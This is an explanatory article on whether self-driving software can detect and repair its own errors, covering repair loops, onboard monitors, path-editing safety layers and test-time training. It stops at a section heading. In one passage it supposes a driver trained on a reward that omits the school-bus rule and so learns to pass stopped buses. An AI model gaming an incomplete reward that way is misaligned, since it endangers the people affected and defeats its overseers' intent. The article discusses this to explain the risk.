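# Can self-driving software find and correct its own errors?

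## The claim and how a self-driving system works

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task without a human. Its most familiar use is the robotaxi, a driverless taxi. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By the summer of 2026, it had nearly 4,000 robotaxis in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller services.

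Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes how self-driving vehicles have driven into flooded streets, closed roads and an active emergency scene. Each of these is a failure, meaning driving behaviour that breaks a stated requirement. Failures result from faults, which are defects in the code, parameters, training data or learned weights.

People often claim that computers will keep making mistakes until their algorithms can identify and correct their own flaws. Self-driving software is a good test case because its mistakes happen in public and several companies have said that their software already does part of this work. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Software doesn't need to repair itself for its errors to be fixed, since people can do it, and a program that repairs itself after a failure has still failed once. The remaining questions are how much of the repair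 work software can take over and whether that removes errors faster than new ones turn up on the road.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older design, called modular, splits the driving task among separate parts. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes four. Perception combines data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Localisation works out where the vehicle is. Planning draws a short path towards the next point on the route, and control turns that path into steering and speed commands. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times in one traffic situation, and every output changes what the sensors detect next.

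One possible error is passing a stopped school bus. In the United States, a driver must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and on an undivided road this applies to traffic in both directions. Robotaxis have broken school bus rules on real streets. In a modular system, the perception part might output "school bus, 30 metres ahead, red lights flashing", and the planning part might contain a rule, written by an engineer, that makes the car stop short of a school bus ahead with flashing red lights and wait until they go off.

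When the car drives past anyway, the engineer can check each part's records. Perception may not have detected the lights, or localisation may have put the bus on the far side of a median strip that doesn't exist. Or both may have worked, but the rule covers only buses in the car's own lane, and this one was facing the other way. In that last case, the engineer can edit one condition, read the new rule, and predict fairly well what it will do.

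An end-to-end system has no such rule to edit. One trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor data into a planned path. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one signal inside the network affects the next. Nobody types the weights in. In the simplest form of training, the network proposes a path, a formula called the loss $L$ measures how far that path lies from what an expert driver did, and each weight $w$ moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

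$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. After many millions of these steps, the network drives roughly as the expert did in the recorded examples.

If this car passes the school bus, engineers probably can't correct the error by changing a single weight. They usually collect examples of cars stopping correctly and train the software again. But the same weights also affect how the car responds to city buses, parked fire engines and yellow vans, so the new version may stop for the school bus but also stop needlessly behind a delivery van. Engineers call that a regression, meaning a case the old software handled correctly and the new software gets wrong.

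Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, named the two kinds of programming Software 1.0 and Software 2.0. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) summarises his view that a programmer writes explicit instructions in Software 1.0, while in Software 2.0 people label data and maintain the infrastructure around the dataset, and an optimisation procedure searches for the weights. Software 2.0 therefore still takes a great deal of human work, but people choose examples of the behaviour instead of programming it directly.

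Modular and end-to-end designs overlap. Perception in a modular system usually relies on trained networks too, so an engineer who traces the school bus failure to perception still has to deal with weights. Waymo's system, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), falls between the two designs. The parts of its model exchange long lists of numbers that the training produced, and the training signal runs back through all of them, as in an end-to-end system. The model also outputs a readable description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, so an engineer could check whether the bus was on the list of objects. That wouldn't be enough to explain the failure, since the unreadable numbers also influence the path.

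The companies disagree about which design is safer. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start.

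Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their review, reasoning that debugging one is much like analysing any other neural network and that many existing techniques need access to internal modules. Much of the research on finding faults in driving software therefore covers modular systems, a design that several developers are moving away from.

### Correcting an action and repairing the software

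A car can avoid a mistake without correcting the fault that would have caused it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system in the company's vehicles that checks every path the driving model generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that fails. Suppose the driving model generates a path past the school bus and the safety system stops the car. The children cross safely, but the driving model still has the fault and generates the same kind of path at the next bus the following morning.

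Runtime correction replaces an unsafe action during the drive, usually without changing the software that proposed it. A repair is a lasting change to the software that stops the failure from recurring. Software researchers make nearly the same distinction between "healing" and "repair". *Automatic Software Repair*, a 2018 survey, distinguishes state repair, which alters a running program's state, from behavioural repair, which alters its code. *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (2020) reserves the terms "self-healing" and "self-repairing" for processes without human supervision.

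*Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) compares two programs from ordinary computing that show the difference. ClearView works on a running program, checking conditions that the values in the processor's registers should satisfy. When the values violate a condition, ClearView restores it without changing the source code. GenProg rewrites the source code, but it needs test cases as input, so it cannot work on a program in live use. The test cases matter for the claim because somebody has to specify the right answers before GenProg can search for a patch that produces them.

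The ambition to build software that repairs itself is not new. *Software that Learns from its Own Failures* (2015) traces data structures that repair their own state back to 1980, and dates organised research on automatic repair to the 2000s. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) describes the most ambitious version, in which a program writes and applies its own patches while it runs, without human involvement, and improves with every error. Such a patch counts as a repair even though it happens at runtime, because it stays in the program. The problem in a car is that the new software would be driving before anyone had tested it.

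### The five steps of a repair

Between a failure on the road and a better car there are five pieces of work:

1. **Notice.** Someone or something has to register that the car passed the bus. If no child was crossing there was no crash, and nothing on board need have raised an alarm.
2. **Diagnose.** Find the cause: a missed light, a rule with a gap, too few school buses in the training data.
3. **Change.** Edit the rule, or train the network again on better examples.
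4. **Check.** Test the new version on this bus, on other buses, in rain and at dusk, and on everything the old version already did well.
5. **Release.** Decide that the new version may drive, and send it to the fleet.

In conventional software engineering, testing means noticing an error, and debugging means locating, explaining and repairing the fault that caused it. Shaw and colleagues found that researchers have paid far more attention to testing driving systems than to debugging them.

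Waymo's published repair loop follows this order, but it includes no separate step for establishing the cause. A trained model called the Critic, which judges driving behaviour, flags a poor piece of driving. Waymo then generates better alternative behaviour for the same event and uses it as training data. The retrained driver goes through simulation, where the Critic verifies the fix, and it reaches the road only after Waymo confirms the absence of unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Retraining may make it unnecessary to establish the cause, because if good examples are enough to change the behaviour, nobody needs to know which weights were at fault. But if the cause was a camera that could not resolve the stop arm at dusk, or a batch of wrong labels, the extra examples could correct the driving on the flagged street and leave the fault in place everywhere else.

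### Three readings of the claim

"Correcting its own errors" can mean several things, and companies often don't say which one they mean. In the weakest sense, *automatic change*, the software changes its behaviour after a failure without anyone writing the specific fix. Every trained network can meet this standard, since training changes its behaviour without anyone writing the change. A stronger sense adds *self-diagnosis*, in which the software also detects the failure and identifies its cause. The strongest adds *self-approval*, in which the software also determines what counts as an error and approves its own new version for use on the road.

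Evidence that a system changes automatically does not show that it can approve its own changes. Suppose a company trains a driver in simulation with a numerical reward that deducts points for collisions and delay but omits the rule against passing a stopped school bus. On a simulated street where no child steps out, passing the bus causes no collision and saves twenty seconds, so training will push the driver towards passing it. The automatic change works as designed, without an engineer touching the code, and the car breaks the law more consistently. Training cannot detect this error because it evaluates the driver only by the reward, which omits the rule.

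Whatever decides whether a given piece of driving was right or wrong is called the test oracle. A system that diagnoses its own failures still needs one. Waymo presents the Critic as protection against a driver "grading its own homework", and a separate judge is surely better than none. Yet the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, as Waymo said in 2025. If that model barely registers a stop arm, the Critic may miss what the Driver missed. (This is an inference from the design; Waymo has not reported such a case.)

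Requiring self-approval is arguably unfair, since human drivers learn from their mistakes without writing the traffic code or marking their own driving tests. Software could correct many errors under a standard that people set and maintain, and most people would probably prefer that arrangement. But the claim would then need restating, because the software could not be expected to find a mistake in the standard itself.

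### What people have claimed

At a PyTorch developer conference in 2019, Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described a goal that his team half-jokingly called "Operation Vacation". He wanted to automate training, calibration and evaluation so that Autopilot would keep improving while the engineers were on holiday. Autopilot was a driver-assistance product that kept a car in its lane and away from the vehicle ahead, with a human still responsible. Its 48 networks made 1,000 different predictions and took 70,000 hours of processor time to train, and the team could not let any prediction get worse from one version to the next.

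His condition was that the data labelling team would stay and keep curating and improving the datasets. Electrek, reporting on the talk, said the condition was that new data kept arriving from the fleet. These conditions differ considerably. If the labellers stay, people still supply the right answers, and Operation Vacation aims to automate making and checking changes to the system.

Waabi (2022), a company that develops self-driving trucks, made the stronger claim that its simulator teaches its driving software to learn from its mistakes "without human intervention". The simulator rebuilds real places from sensor recordings, searches for traffic situations that the software handles badly, and gives feedback after each decision. In Waabi's example of a lane merge, the novice version collides with another vehicle, a later version brakes to let it pass, and the most advanced version speeds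 up slightly and merges smoothly. Waabi contrasted this with the "painstaking manual code adjustments" of older methods. It thus claims that the simulator detects errors automatically and that the software changes automatically. Waabi published no measurements with this claim, and did not explain who sets the standard behind the feedback or who approves a new version.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that any such process can finish. He wrote *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* in August 2023, days after California regulators had allowed Waymo and its then rival Cruise to run robotaxis across San Francisco around the clock. He argued that no one can list all the odd things that can happen on a road, and that a system that depends on resemblance to its training data will always meet something new. Within a week of the regulators' decision, a driverless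 car had got stuck in concrete. A person who comes upon a parade for the first time can reason that there are many people around and that it would be wise to wait. If Marcus is right, a repair loop will never run out of new errors to fix, however well each repair goes.

Events since then support him only in part. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, all serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. So far, then, an endless supply of strange situations has not led to a large number of serious crashes caused by the software. But strange situations keep occurring. On the Fourth of July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked intersections after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks.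 Entrepreneur reported that a federal regulator wrote that month that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", which suggests that some of the situations the industry calls unforeseeable could have been listed in advance.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who has served as senior safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in IEEE Spectrum's 2023 article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that taking the driver out of the car moves human error rather than removing it. The error shifts from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, into the coding, where it is hidden and harder to deal with. Her example is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. By Cruise's account, a faulty model estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the correct lidar data. She added that models go out of date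 as streets and vehicles change, so someone must keep maintaining them.

Defant (2026), however, insists in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* on the comparison with human drivers, noting that 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024. He asks how often errors happen and Cummings asks who made them, so both can be right. Her point has a practical side that crash rates leave out. Unlike a tired driver's mistake, a software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, and its repair reaches all of those cars too.

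In 2026, Waymo's position is more guarded than Waabi's was. The Critic examines the millions of miles that the cars drive each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, which Waymo says frees its engineers for "the most complex edge cases". Automatic labelling sorts the relevant data before the models are retrained, and human experts still take part in every decision to deploy. In effect, Waymo claims that software finds errors and does much of the work of correcting them and checking the corrections, while people remain responsible for the release. Waymo does not say how many complex cases are left for its engineers.

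## Correcting an error while the car is driving

People can spend weeks deciding whether a new software version may drive, but runtime correction has to happen within a few seconds when, for example, a car is about to pass a school bus. In that time, systems on board must detect that the planned path is bad and replace it with a better action.

### How a monitor warns of failure

A monitor is an onboard program that tracks the driving system and warns when that system is likely to fail. It can't compare the planned path with the correct one, because if the correct path were available, the car would follow it. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs.

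One sign of a possible error is the driving network's uncertainty. A network that looks for flashing lights usually outputs a probability, and a value near 50% suggests that the image doesn't clearly show whether a light is flashing. But a network can also output 99% for something unlike anything in its training data. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, decided against using such probabilities because they are known to be unreliable in complex networks.

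Another sign is disagreement between networks that engineers train separately for the same task and run side by side. The networks tend to agree on scenes that the training data covered well and are less likely to agree elsewhere. But running five networks takes roughly five times the computing power of running one, and networks trained on the same wrong labels can make the same mistake.

A monitor can also measure how much the current scene differs from the training data. Engineers record the signals inside the network while it processes its training images and fit a statistical distribution to them. The monitor then calculates how improbable the signals from the current scene are under that distribution. This identifies unusual scenes, but an unusual sight, such as a bright purple delivery van, doesn't always make the car drive badly.

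Stocco and colleagues used reconstruction error in an early monitor called SelfOracle. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a camera image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder was trained only on normal driving, so it rebuilds a sunny road well and a rainstorm at night badly. The warning signal is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The researchers fitted a curve to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold far out in its tail, so that normal images would seldom cross it. They tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations with rain, snow and darkness that were absent from the driving networks' training data. It predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, and raised false alarms in 1% of normal driving.

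*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the main criticism of SelfOracle, that it has no access to the driving network's internal workings. SelfOracle shares only a training set with that network, so it will probably raise no alarm when the network misreads a clear, ordinary image.

That suggests looking inside the network, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than one might expect. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares monitors on LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and on VAD, an end-to-end planner. It scores each monitor by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher risk value than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

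For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as bad if the matched lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. Distance from the training data scored 0.729 at best. A small network trained on labelled failures scored 0.780 using LaneSegNet's internal signals, while one using only the finished map scored 0.825 and flagged about a third of all frames. The ordering was the same for VAD, where internal signals scored 0.868 and a monitor given only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal signals to the better monitor produced no statistically clear gain on either system.

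The VAD comparison looks slightly unfair, since the researchers defined failure by how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one, and the better monitor had the planned path as an input. They repeated the comparison with failures that can't be identified from the path alone, such as touching the road boundary, and access to the model's internals still gave no clear improvement. However, the best monitors had to be trained on labelled failures. Measuring distance from the training data requires no labelled failures, which may matter more when the next failure is of a new kind.

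### Why most alarms can be false

A score of 0.924 sounds close to perfect, but AUROC takes no account of how rare failures are. Suppose that a car is about to fail in one second out of every 10,000. Its monitor catches 95% of the failing seconds and raises a false alarm in 1% of the normal ones. (These numbers are invented, although 1% is also SelfOracle's false alarm rate.) In 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours of driving, the monitor produces on average 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

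$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094$$

which is about 1 in 106.

A car that braked at every alarm would brake about once every 100 seconds, nearly always needlessly. It would brake less often if the false alarms came in bunches. Needless braking is itself dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Catching more failures would hardly help, since even a monitor that caught every one would be right only once in 101 alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 10,500 normal seconds. Engineers can set SelfOracle's threshold roughly that strictly, but it would then miss more failures.

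As the car fails less often, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If the car is about to fail in only one of every million seconds and the monitor stays the same, about one alarm in 10,500 is real.

Monitors can still be useful, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the car does next. An emergency stop in a live lane is dangerous. Handing control to a simple rule-based planner makes the drive somewhat slower and less smooth. Rejecting one path and taking another may have no effect that a passenger would notice. Most recent work therefore looks for responses gentler than an emergency stop.

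### Blocking or editing the path

Waymo's cars have a separate safety system, called the onboard validation layer, that blocks unlawful or physically impossible paths and steps in when a path risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so the layer is partly learned. The company doesn't explain what the car does after the layer blocks a path, or whether the layer forms its own picture of the scene. It also gives no figures for how often the layer steps in, how often it does so needlessly, or what it misses. The design is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how well it works.

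Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, published both the mechanism and the numbers for a system that edits paths until they obey traffic law. They added it to Apollo, an open-source modular driving system, between the part that plans and the part that steers. REDriver needs each law as a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. In shortened form, the Chinese rule for red lights reads

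$$\Box\big((\text{light}=\text{red}\,\wedge\, d<2\,\wedge\,\neg\,\text{right turn})\rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,3]}\,(v<0.5)\big)$$

The box means "at all times" and the diamond means "at some point in the next three seconds". Whenever the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line and not turning right, its speed $v$ must drop below half a metre per second within three seconds. People added the 2 metres and the three seconds, which aren't in the legal text, to make a vague law precise enough to compute.

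The formula also yields a number, called robustness, that measures how far a planned path is from breaking the rule. A path breaks the rule if its robustness is zero or below. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the car starts 44 metres from the stop line and plans to be just past it after eight seconds, when the light will be red. Robustness here is the distance to the line minus 2 metres, so it falls from 42 at the start to 28.66, 17.17 and finally 6.15 at six seconds. REDriver intervenes when robustness is below a chosen threshold, here 10, so it picks the six-second point.

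REDriver then calculates which quantity would raise the margin most. Changing the speed at that point has almost no effect, while each extra metre of distance adds 0.5. The margin is 3.85 too low, so REDriver moves the planned position at the six-second mark back by 7.7 metres (3.85 ÷ 0.5). It leaves the rest of the path unchanged and sends the edited path to the steering and brakes. The whole check takes less than 2.5 milliseconds on average.

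The researchers tested this in a simulator at three junctions where Apollo tended to break the traffic-light law, running each case 100 times. Apollo alone obeyed the law in 40 runs at one junction, 18 at another and 45 at a T-junction. With REDriver at its best setting, the figures were 99, 96 and 55. At the two junctions with large gains, Apollo often broke the law by being too cautious, such as by stopping at a green light, and REDriver made it go. At the T-junction, traffic was heavy and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command, which overrides any edited path.

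REDriver's results depend heavily on the threshold. At the second junction, raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 cut the number of lawful runs from 96 to 35 and increased the share of planned paths that REDriver altered from under 4% to over 40%. Setting the threshold too high causes false alarms, which here lead to needless edits rather than needless braking.

REDriver also assumes that the sensor data are accurate. If someone wrote the school bus law as a formula and perception missed the flashing lights, REDriver would find no violation, and the car would drive past the bus. Enforcing a rule on board can fix a planner that ignores what the car has detected, but it can't fix errors in perception.

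### Asking the planner for another proposal

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) returns the decision to the learned planner with a record of what the planner just got wrong, whereas an edit moves one point on a path.

The planner builds a drive from half-second pieces of motion, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,024. It proposes a piece, and a separate network, the collision critic, predicts whether that piece will lead to a collision within about two and a half seconds. If the critic predicts no collision, the car carries out the motion. Otherwise the piece goes into a list of rejected pieces, and the planner proposes again with that list as part of its input. The loop ends when the critic accepts a proposal or after a fixed number of attempts, five in the main tests.

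The list is important because a planner that draws again from the same probabilities tends to choose something close to the move that was just rejected. Guo and colleagues measured the difference in Waymax, a simulator that uses eight-second recorded Waymo scenes. With its correction loop switched off, the planner collided in 2.20% of scenes. A planner trained by reinforcement learning that only drew again after each rejection collided in 2.09%. With the full loop, the rate was 1.68%, about a quarter lower than with the loop off. The best competing planner collided in 2.36% of scenes. On nuPlan, another simulation benchmark, the loop cut collisions from 2.45% to 2.04%.

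The researchers tested the critic, a monitor, at three alarm thresholds. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, and progress is the distance the car covered relative to an expert driver.

| Alarm threshold | Precision | Collisions caught | Warning time | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.2% |
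| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | about 1 s | 2.00% | 94.7% |

At the lowest threshold, the car avoids the most collisions but makes over a fifth less progress because of alarms, most of them false. At the highest threshold, nearly every alarm is correct, but most collisions happen without one, and a warning of about a second leaves little time to brake. Guo and colleagues chose the middle threshold, which misses about a quarter of the collisions. The extra computing time is modest, with an eight-second scene taking 0.43 seconds instead of 0.36.

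Guo and colleagues call this self-correction, and the term is fair when applied to the car's actions. But the planner's weights stay the same, and the list of rejected moves doesn't carry over to the next drive. The critic also checks only for collisions, so it would let the car pass a stopped school bus as long as no child stepped out. Guo and colleagues list other kinds of error as future work.

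### Handing control to a simpler driver

If the learned planner caused the error, rerunning it may not be the best way to correct it. An older arrangement, called Simplex, pairs a capable controller that drives most of the time with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is in doubt. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built something similar for end-to-end systems.

Argus takes the path from the driving network and predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds. It does the same for surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, enlarging the boxes around them to allow for prediction errors. If the car's box is going to overlap another, and the collision isn't moving further off between checks, Argus records a hazard. It also records one if the car is about to run a stop signal or is standing still for no valid reason. A rule-based driver takes over only when Argus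 has recorded hazards in most of a short run of recent checks, and it returns control after 20 clear checks in a row.

The rule-based driver plots a route around fixed obstacles and sets its speed with a standard formula for following the car in front. Argus treats a pedestrian or a red light as a car ahead, so the same formula stops the vehicle.

Wang and colleagues added Argus, a safety layer, to three end-to-end driving systems and tested them in the CARLA simulator on 220 short routes and 20 long ones, all full of hazards. Argus raised the share of short routes that the systems finished without a violation from 14–17% to 33–40%, and cut collisions on those routes by about half. Violations also fell sharply on the long routes, but even with Argus, no system finished a long route without a violation.

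Argus caught 94% of the situations that needed a takeover, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary. That share is far higher than one real alarm in 106, but these routes were built to be dangerous, and the three systems failed on most of them. In ordinary traffic, with a competent driver, real hazards would be far rarer and a larger share of the takeovers would be unnecessary.

Perception was again a weak point. Argus took about 365 milliseconds to build its picture of the surroundings from camera images, and a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 5 metres in that time. When the researchers gave it perfect information from the simulator, this step took under 4 milliseconds and there were no more failures to obey stop signals.

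Wang and colleagues also compared Argus with REDriver on Apollo. Apollo completed 13% of the short routes cleanly on its own, 30% with REDriver, and 37% with Argus.

### When a safe action ruins the trip

Argus counts standing still as a hazard because a stopped car won't hit anything, but it may block a junction and won't reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) separates platform safety, meaning that the car doesn't collide or leave the road, from whether the car can still complete its trip.

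Suppose a robotaxi must pick up a passenger on the right-hand side of a road, and its planner keeps it in the left lane. The car is safe the whole time, so a collision monitor never raises an alarm. But after the last gap in traffic has passed, the car can't reach the pick-up point.

Tsai and Hariri created such faults in a simple highway simulator. Their faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted zones or used up a limited travel budget. They ran 108 trips with each safety method. With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its trips. With a Simplex system that monitored only platform safety, it also completed 44%, and the system detected none of the faults. A monitor that checked whether the car was currently breaking a trip rule detected 41% of the faults, but the completion rate stayed at 44% because it was usually too late to recover once a violation was visible.

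Their own monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or lose its last way of completing the trip. The monitor raised the completion rate to 73%. The rate was 52% when it simulated only one step ahead and 72% when it simulated four. In trips without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it simulated.

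The fallback driver had stepped in on all 30 trips that still failed. Most of these trips were in dense traffic, and 24 included a failure of platform safety. Better detection would have helped in some cases, but the main problem was that the fallback could do little that was useful after the alarm. It could slow down and keep to its lane, but it could not plan a new route.

### Changing the weights during the drive

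These methods all leave the driving network unchanged, but test-time training changes its weights while it is in use, without labels or an engineer. *Centaur* (2025) describes a simple version for driving. The planner scores many possible paths, and Centaur groups similar ones. If several groups score highly, the network is uncertain. Centaur calculates how each weight should change to reduce that uncertainty, averages the result over recent moments, and makes one small update to the weights. It can do the calculation on separate hardware so that it barely delays the driving.

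The attraction is that conditions change faster than anyone can retrain a network. A car that learned mostly in clear weather may enter a fog bank and have to cope within seconds. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapt only a few weights, on average 0.11% of the total, which rescale the signals inside the network. At each step these weights move to reduce

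$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-q_i\log q_i-(1-q_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how uncertain the perception output is. Each $q_i$ is a probability, such as the probability that an object is present, and the term is largest when $q_i$ is 50%. The second term compares the car's actual position $p_t$ with the position $\hat p_t$ that the network predicted a moment ago, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this comparison.

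On recorded drives with severe artificial fog, noise or brightness changes, the method reversed an average of 36% of the increase in path error and 30% of the increase in collisions that these conditions caused. Each update took about 20 milliseconds. This is a real gain for a method that needs no new labels, although most of the increase in both remained.

A network can become more decisive without becoming more accurate. If, in fog, it gives a 40% probability that a bus's red lights are flashing, the quickest way to make it more decisive is to push that probability towards zero, which makes the car more certain that it may pass. Fang and colleagues added the comparison of positions because of this danger. They also keep an update only if it makes the earlier prediction fit the car's actual position better.

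But that test doesn't measure safety, and it may work less well on a real robotaxi than on recordings. In the recordings, the tested software was not in control, so the car's actual position carried independent information about how to drive. When the software drives the car itself, the position mostly reflects its own plan. If it planned to pass the school bus and did so, prediction and position agree, and the test finds nothing wrong. (This is an inference from the method, not a result that Fang and colleagues report.)

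The changes can also add up. Fang and colleagues limit how far each update may move from a running average of recent weights, but the average moves too, so nothing keeps the network close to the version that left the factory. In their tests, they restored the original weights after each recorded scene or after each sample, so the results don't show how the network would drive after a whole day of updates. Restoring the weights regularly would be a sensible precaution on a real car, but it would also discard whatever the car had learned, so the change would no longer count as a repair.

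*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) instead guides the network more explicitly, using a memory of earlier cases. Adding to the memory requires no further training. An engineer could at least read through the stored cases, which is hard to do with thousands of slightly altered weights.

Before a release, a company tests one version of the software and installs it in every car. With test-time training, each car then changes its copy as it drives. Two robotaxis that spend the morning in different parts of a city will be running different networks by noon, and nobody will have tested how either one handles school buses. If one then passes a stopped school bus, engineers need the exact weights it had at that moment to reproduce the error. Even with those weights, they must work out whether the fault was in the released version or came from a later update. A good adaptation helps only the car that made it unless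 someone collects it, tests it and sends it to the rest of the fleet.

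## Finding failures in driving records and simulation

Fixing an error across the whole fleet starts with evidence that something went wrong. After a drive, a program can spend minutes analyzing a scene that the car had half a second to handle, and it can use what happened next. It can also search simulated traffic for failures that no car has had yet. Both approaches require a way to decide which driving was wrong.

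### Deciding what counts as a failure

A collision is easy to recognise because the sensors register the impact, but most bad driving leaves no such trace. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, the recording shows an uneventful drive. A car that forces its way into a queue may be rude without breaking any law, and one that pulls out without detecting a cyclist may avoid hitting the cyclist only by luck. A program can find these cases only by comparing the driving with a standard that somebody has supplied, called a test oracle.

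The simplest standards come from physics. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. A very low value reveals the near miss with the cyclist but not the school bus failure, because the car is never on course to hit the bus.

Traffic law does cover the bus, but people have to turn the law into rules a program can compute, as they did for REDriver's red-light rule, and foresee the exceptions. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that was correct depends on how much the car endangered people nearby. They call correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions" and doubt that anyone can specify it completely.

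Engineers can also judge the software against human drivers. Measuring how far its path lies from an expert's takes little effort, but it treats one path as the only right answer. Waymo's rater feedback score accepts several good paths. Experts draw three reference paths for each scene and score each one, and the software's path gets a score based on the nearest. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveCritic* that this requires a lot of expensive human work and that, without a public scoring guide, outsiders can't tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

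Waymo (2026) has built the Reference Driver, a model of how a careful and competent human would respond to a dangerous encounter. It simulates the person revising their beliefs as the situation develops, then braking, swerving or doing both. After a crash that another road user started, engineers can compare the software's response with the model's.

Waymo also collects complaints from riders and local residents, which are a cruder source. Their advantage is that they don't come from the software. But riders are probably more likely to complain about hard braking than about an illegal manoeuvre that felt comfortable.

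### Rule scores and learned critics

Researchers often combine physical and legal rules into one score. One widely used score, EPDMS, rates a planned path of about four seconds. It multiplies the results for serious violations, such as causing a collision or running a red light, by a weighted average of its scores for progress, lane keeping, comfort and time to collision. A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds.

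Song and colleagues applied the score to recorded drives by trained human drivers. If the score matched expert judgement, these drivers should have scored close to 1, but they averaged 0.90 on one set of recordings and 0.92 on another. They lost points mainly on progress and lane keeping, often because they had slowed down for a good reason or steered around a stopped vehicle.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) took human driving with low rule scores, cut it into 33,577 two-second windows, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable. People judged only 15.3% of the windows to be failures. Engineers who relied on low rule scores to find bad driving in such a collection would spend most of their time looking at reasonable driving.

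DriveJudge, the critic trained on these labels, first uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to decide which of seven rules apply in the scene. Ordinary code then computes the scores for those rules. If people had approved the driving despite a low score on some rule, that rule counted as irrelevant to the scene during training. The test used 1,083 windows, of which 23.3% were failures.

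| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule score (EPDMS) | 66.9% | 0.577 |
| Gemini 3.1, not fine-tuned | 65.7% | 0.566 |
| GPT-5.4, not fine-tuned | 76.7% | 0.486 |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 80.9% | 0.789 |

A judge that approved every window would be right 76.7% of the time, so GPT-5.4's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Its AUROC shows that it was no better than guessing at ranking good driving above bad. DriveJudge is much better, but it still ranks about one in five pairs of good and bad windows in the wrong order. The comparison also puts the rule score at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues chose the windows for their low rule scores.

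A learned critic still depends on human judgement. Song and colleagues trained one to choose the better of two paths, and it agreed 76% of the time with the paper's main author, who labelled the entire test set. If the people who label the training examples don't know the school bus rules, the critic will learn that driving past a stopped bus is reasonable.

### How a fleet selects events

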